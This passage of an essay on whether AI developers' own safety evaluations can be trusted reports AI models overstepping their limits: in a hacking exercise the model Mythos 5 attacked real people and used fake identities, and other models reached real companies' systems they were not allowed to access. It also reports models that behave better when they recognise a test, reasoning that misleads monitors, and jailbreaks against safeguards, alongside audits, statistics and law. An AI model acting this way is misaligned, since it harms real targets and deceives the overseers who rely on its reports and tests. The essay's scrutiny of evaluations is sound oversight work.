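AISI accepted part of the blame. According to The Record, it said its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the conduct "to some degree". XenoSpectrum reports that faulty instructions in some exercises put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. AISI still said the conduct went further than it had anticipated.

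Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the incident would mostly be a lesson about labelling exercises clearly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it was by replaying the incident in a simulation for AISI, which they describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

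On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary that the model then works from. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four additions that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions.

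A section explicitly telling the model not to attack mostly worked, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning that models used about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 saw signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the cause were simply confusion, some of the mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

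Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and actions in three models, all Anthropic's.

A more basic objection to the replays is that the models in them were in a simulation, so a model that said so was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. They argue that evaluators should still treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had also talked about a simulation when its target was real. AISI had an interest in finding the model at fault, because that would reduce the blame on its own set-up. Anthropic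 had the opposite interest but reached a similar conclusion.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's analysis and confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

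According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations also agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models did much better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, never attacked in AISI's replays, but its written reasoning more often raised the possibility that someone was evaluating its alignment. If recognising tests explains the improvement, the model's good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

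### Anthropic revises its own account

Anthropic had by then disclosed four other incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises built by a partner company. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic reported three of the incidents on July 30 after searching about 141,000 records of model runs. It found the fourth in August while collecting records for METR, which had not yet begun its investigation. The original search had missed this incident because it left out some runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

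In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have believed that their targets were part of the exercise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints, which includes a letter telling the US Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later gave up that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

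The original account relied on the models' own written reasoning. By September Anthropic had run its own replay tests and decided that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" based on that reasoning. Giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its target was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same computer output without the surrounding task. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign in these four incidents of a goal beyond the exercise or of attempts to hide evidence.

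Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models would do so about 30% of the time.

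Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This fits with METR's later doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, though the examples behind those doubts have not been made public.

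These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour. Outsiders would have had difficulty finding the four incidents, and the company published the full record of the worst one so that others could check its analysis. Its August report also revealed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months, and that it had let unmonitored AI agents reach sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company for disclosing alarming facts that it did not have to. These admissions, like the Michigan unemployment agency's review of its own fraud findings, are more credible because they are embarrassing. The credit is limited, though, because Anthropic's first explanation was too favourable to its own product and METR was about to see the records anyway.

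### When outsiders repeated a published test

The METR and AISI reviews checked arguments and conduct. Outsiders less often repeat a developer's safety test and get a number to compare with the original. Developers often keep the test questions private so that nobody can train a model on them.

In early 2025, Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced a safeguard that uses separate models to screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get past the safeguard on every forbidden question. About 180 people spent over 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. That February, the company let anyone try to break an updated version. After roughly 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

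The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first version also refused many harmless questions, which made it too strict to sell, and nearly twice as many people tried to break the second. A group of 180 can easily miss an attack that only one person in 339 finds. Still, "nobody broke it in 3,000 hours" was a weaker assurance than it sounded, and Anthropic itself published the evidence for that.

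Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found a much larger gap in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked 12 published defences against misuse that companies and universities had designed. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The designers had usually tested against a fixed set of known attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues adjusted theirs to each defence, as a determined attacker would. The original figures were accurate only for the attacks tested, much as Epic's were accurate only for the wrong definition of sepsis.

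The best-known mismatch between a developer's claim and an outside test concerns a model's ability rather than its safety. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, when no other model had exceeded 2%. The research group Epoch AI had written the problems with OpenAI's funding. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the newly released public version of o3, which scored about 10%.

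Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and it had tested the model on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The public model was also a different version, which OpenAI had tuned for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but the headline used the higher one. A customer who read only the headline would have expected 2.5 times the performance the product delivered.

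The dispute is now of historical interest. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is harder than the problems o3 attempted. The best score on that tier was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025.

### Rivals and governments as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on the same day. As competitors, they had the skill to find faults in each other's models and no reason to hide them.

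The results were mixed. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In its tests for false statements, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made fewer false statements but also gave fewer correct answers. Which models did better therefore depended on how much a wrong answer mattered. Both companies had developed their tests on their own models, which may have favoured one side or the other, and the exercise covered only models already on sale.

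Government institutes can test models before release, with access that a competitor would not get. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The public learned of these findings from OpenAI, and a developer can choose which findings to announce.

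METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### Access on the developer's terms

Most of these checks depended on the developer's cooperation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside.

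METR's published verdicts are the best evidence against the charge of bias, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments in public, but they don't resolve the point about power. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had seen extensive internal data. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason, but readers who previously had to trust Anthropic's account of the evidence now have to trust METR's.

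Outsiders also learn about a company's safety work from its employees. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

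OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still frighten staff by how it enforces that rule. Judging whether the penalty was fair would require knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share.

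## What the cases imply for trusting AI developers' own evaluations

The risk-score cases suggest an argument for distrusting the safety evaluations that AI developers run on their own models:

1. When outsiders checked what vendors claimed for risk scores, the systems often did worse than claimed, or the claim meant less than buyers had thought.
2. This happened partly because the people testing the systems had an interest in the result, picked their own measures, replaced versions quickly, limited outsiders' access and quoted results without a baseline.
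3. AI developers test their own models under the same conditions.
4. Their safety claims are therefore probably too favourable as well, and readers should discount them until outsiders have checked.

The famous failures make the first step look stronger than it is. The wider collections of tests, on heart-disease models and violence-prediction tools, suggest that a typical vendor's claim should be discounted modestly rather than assumed false.

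The conditions in the second step don't guarantee an error either, as COMPAS's accuracy figure showed. A conflict of interest makes mistakes more likely to go unnoticed, but the reader still has to look at the test.

AI developers work under most of these conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Models also change faster than risk scores did, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A missing baseline can mislead as much as it did for PredPol. If novices complete 30% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, the figure means little until someone tests how many they complete with a search engine instead.

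How much a favourable report is worth depends on how often the evaluator would have published the same thing about a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models are dangerous and that every evaluator clears 95% of the safe ones:

| Evaluator | Share of dangerous models it clears | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 2.3% |
| Lenient | 60% | 6.6% |
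| Using a test that measures the wrong thing | 95% | 10% |

The lenient evaluator's all-clear is still evidence of safety, though weak. A report of danger from the same evaluator would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 47%, so it deserves much more weight than an all-clear. A test that measures the wrong thing is worthless even if a completely independent evaluator runs it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

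Outsiders can't check a forecast of AI catastrophe against records, because there are no past catastrophes to count, and waiting to see whether one happens would hardly help. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the true figure is 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the developer's rate and 82% at the higher rate, so getting through those years without one would tell us very little about which rate was correct. This is the biggest reason to trust a reassuring safety claim less than a vendor's AUC, since a wrong AUC will eventually show up in someone's records.

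A sepsis model also gives the same score whether or not anyone is studying it, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, as British evaluators suspected of some newer Claude models. But this weakens outsiders' tests as well as the developer's. If anything, the developer has the advantage, because it can look inside the model and search the logs of its real use.

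Evaluators also have to decide what to test. A risk score has a stated outcome and a known kind of user, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can do harm without being sold, because companies also use their models internally. Outsiders see little of this internal use unless the company lets them in.

Developers know their systems better than outsiders do, which can make their reports more reliable, but only if they look for problems and publish what they find. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident in records that no outsider could have searched unaided. PredPol's vendor also knew its product better than anyone, but it never published the most important comparison.

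Some AI companies have published findings against themselves, which sets them apart from the vendors of risk scores. In the six cases, the most damaging self-assessments came from public agencies in Michigan and Amsterdam. A developer that has published such findings has earned some trust on similar questions. Its record is no reason to trust its competitors, and only a weak reason to trust its own claims about catastrophe, where its staff could be honest and still be wrong.

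### What a clean test record can show

Developers can at least run a great many tests and report that nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record. It is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record is 5%. For large *n*, it is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

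| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 300 in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the tests can't show that it is.

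Even this ceiling assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 100 prompts and rewords each of them 100 times, the 10,000 results may carry little more information than 100 would, in which case the ceiling is closer to 3% than 0.03%. Similarly, if the model detects nine in ten of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 are informative and the ceiling rises to 0.3%, while if it detects all of them, the results provide no ceiling at all.

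Misuse breaks the second assumption because attackers don't choose prompts at random. They look for one that works and then reuse it. A model that fails on only one in a million prompts can therefore fail often in use once someone has posted a working prompt on a forum.

For a catastrophe, even one failure in a million uses could be too many, so developers can't rely on counting test failures alone. They can also argue from layers of protection. If a disaster could happen only when three safeguards all failed, about 300 clean tests of each would put its failure rate below 1%. If the three fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is then below one in a million, which takes 900 tests to show instead of three million. This is a sensible way to build a safety case, but the result depends almost entirely on the safeguards failing independently. In the Mythos 5 hacking incident,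 the model's written reasoning wrongly treated the target as simulated, and monitors that relied on that reasoning would have made the same mistake. Outside reviewers could usefully spend much of their time looking for causes that would defeat several safeguards at once.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using secure access to confidential material, including training records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The next, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and makes them less reliant on what the company tells them. They say the top two aren't yet feasible and that only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, which means no audit available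 today can do so.

The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which evaluate or certify products for others. These contributors are well placed to know what auditors need, but their employers stand to gain from more auditing, so their optimism warrants the same skepticism as a vendor's.

**Access** has the best support from the risk-score cases, provided it includes results. These showed more clearly than the models themselves whether the welfare scores worked. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are incident logs and the full set of internal tests, including those the company left out of its system card. Confidentiality is a real obstacle, but it can often be overcome. Amsterdam, for example, ran reporters' code on its own records and returned only the totals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material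 on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise what auditors can't see directly.

There is less evidence on **who chooses and pays the auditor**. Allegheny County paid for the evaluation of its own tool and published mixed results, and RAND's critical study of the Chicago list had the same federal funder as the list. These cases show that funding from an interested party doesn't always lead to a favorable review. The risk of bias is greater when a commercial auditor wants another contract from the same client. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

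A simpler option is for the government to do the evaluations itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a developer's policy blueprint, argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, prefers competing private verifiers whose licences the government can revoke if their work "does not hold up in the field". That would work well for sepsis alerts, whose failures turn up within months. For catastrophes, there is almost no feedback from the field, so a lax verifier could keep its licence for years, and if developers choose their verifiers, it might also win the most customers. Government testers would not compete for clients, but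 they have interests of their own, as the British institute did when it investigated an incident in its own exercise.

**Registering claims before testing** means writing down the measure and the pass mark in advance. Amsterdam did something close to this, which made failure hard to excuse. COMPAS's vendor, by contrast, later adopted a more generous scale for judging AUCs. But registration doesn't help if the measure is bad. Epic could have registered an AUC measured against billing codes and passed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set the metrics instead of approving the company's choice.

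**Retesting each version** would have answered the Chicago police's objection that the RAND study was obsolete. It can also help a vendor, as it did with Epic's second model. But an audit that takes months can't keep up with a company that releases a model every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when the conditions no longer hold. Auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident, automated monitoring would cover fast-changing parts of the system, and periodic reviews would cover slower-changing matters such as governance.

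**A right to publish** makes the other remedies more useful to the public, since a company can otherwise withhold even an excellent audit. Brundage and colleagues would let companies and auditors release redacted versions and send the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Because of similar redactions, readers of METR's November report on Anthropic had to take much of the evidence on trust. A regulator with the full report could at least check whether the redactions hid anything important.

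All of this costs money and time, and auditors make mistakes too. Suppose auditors examine 200 models, of which ten are dangerous. They catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails the audit** | 8 | 19 |
| **Passes the audit** | 2 | 171 |

Of the 27 models that fail, 19 (about 70%) are safe, while two dangerous models pass and are certified. Delaying 19 safe models may be justified to stop eight dangerous ones, but a false certificate could do more harm than no certificate if it makes customers or regulators less careful. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and they propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

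### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in asking for outside tests. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should have independent external evaluators test those models. The code allows exceptions, for example when a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

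California's SB 53 is the closest American equivalent. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must give the results of risk assessments and describe the role of third-party evaluators "(if any)". Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in the August 2025 version of the bill, but the final law doesn't require an independent audit.

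The law does make some promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty, so the framework works a little like a claim registered in advance. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an analysis for the California Legislature shows how late amendments softened the bill:

- The ban no longer covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.
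- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the law's $500 million threshold.
- Summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally go to a state agency and stay confidential.
- Some kinds of incident count as critical only if they actually cause harm.

The good-faith exemption is reasonable on grounds of fairness, but it would probably have covered most of the misleading claims in the six cases. The narrower definition of incidents is harder to defend, because catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data, and near misses are the best available substitute for the outcome data that exposed bad risk scores.

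New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that amendments adopted the $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write and enforce rules, so the requirements may become more specific. Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

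The federal arrangements are voluntary so far. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models need special handling. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the test is any good. The government also kept its framework for reviewing new models private, Nolan reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

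On September 29, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the accord, they assess whether the company's controls are working, which is useful only if the controls address the right dangers.

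Congress has three serious proposals before it, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
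| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to removing the developer's choice of evaluator. Its evaluators would also test models before companies use them internally, which matters because outsiders now see little of that use. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

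The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, separated two questions that audits often run together. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. A company can fully follow a weak framework, so the auditor's certificate alone would be little evidence of safety. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the same version, adds that most of the bill's triggers for reporting an incident required no harm, unlike some of California's. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would also have reported every year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry.

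### Penalties for false accuracy claims

Regulators can act against a company's exaggerated claims even without an AI safety law. The American company Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The National Law Review reports that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing, although the company said it had also trained the model on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. If the FTC is right, the tool was sold for use on a different population of texts from the one it was built for, which is a familiar problem.

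The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and tell customers about the order. This standard is more useful than a ban on false statements because it requires the company to test a claim before making it. PredPol's claim to be "More Than a Hotspot Tool" might have been true, but under such a rule the company would have needed to compare its product with a hotspot map before printing it. It is still unsettled what evidence is good enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell expects that the evidence will have to cover how the company trained and tested the model.

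Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data. The company advertised a rate of less than one "severe hallucination", or serious invented statement, per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that its figures were "likely inaccurate". In a September 2024 settlement, the company accepted rules on how it discloses and markets its accuracy. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

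If the rate was per summary, then by the 3 ÷ *n* rule the company would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support its claim. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person more than twelve years. Refuting the claim could require far fewer summaries. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an outsider who checked 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. If the company's figure were right, that chance would be only about 3%.
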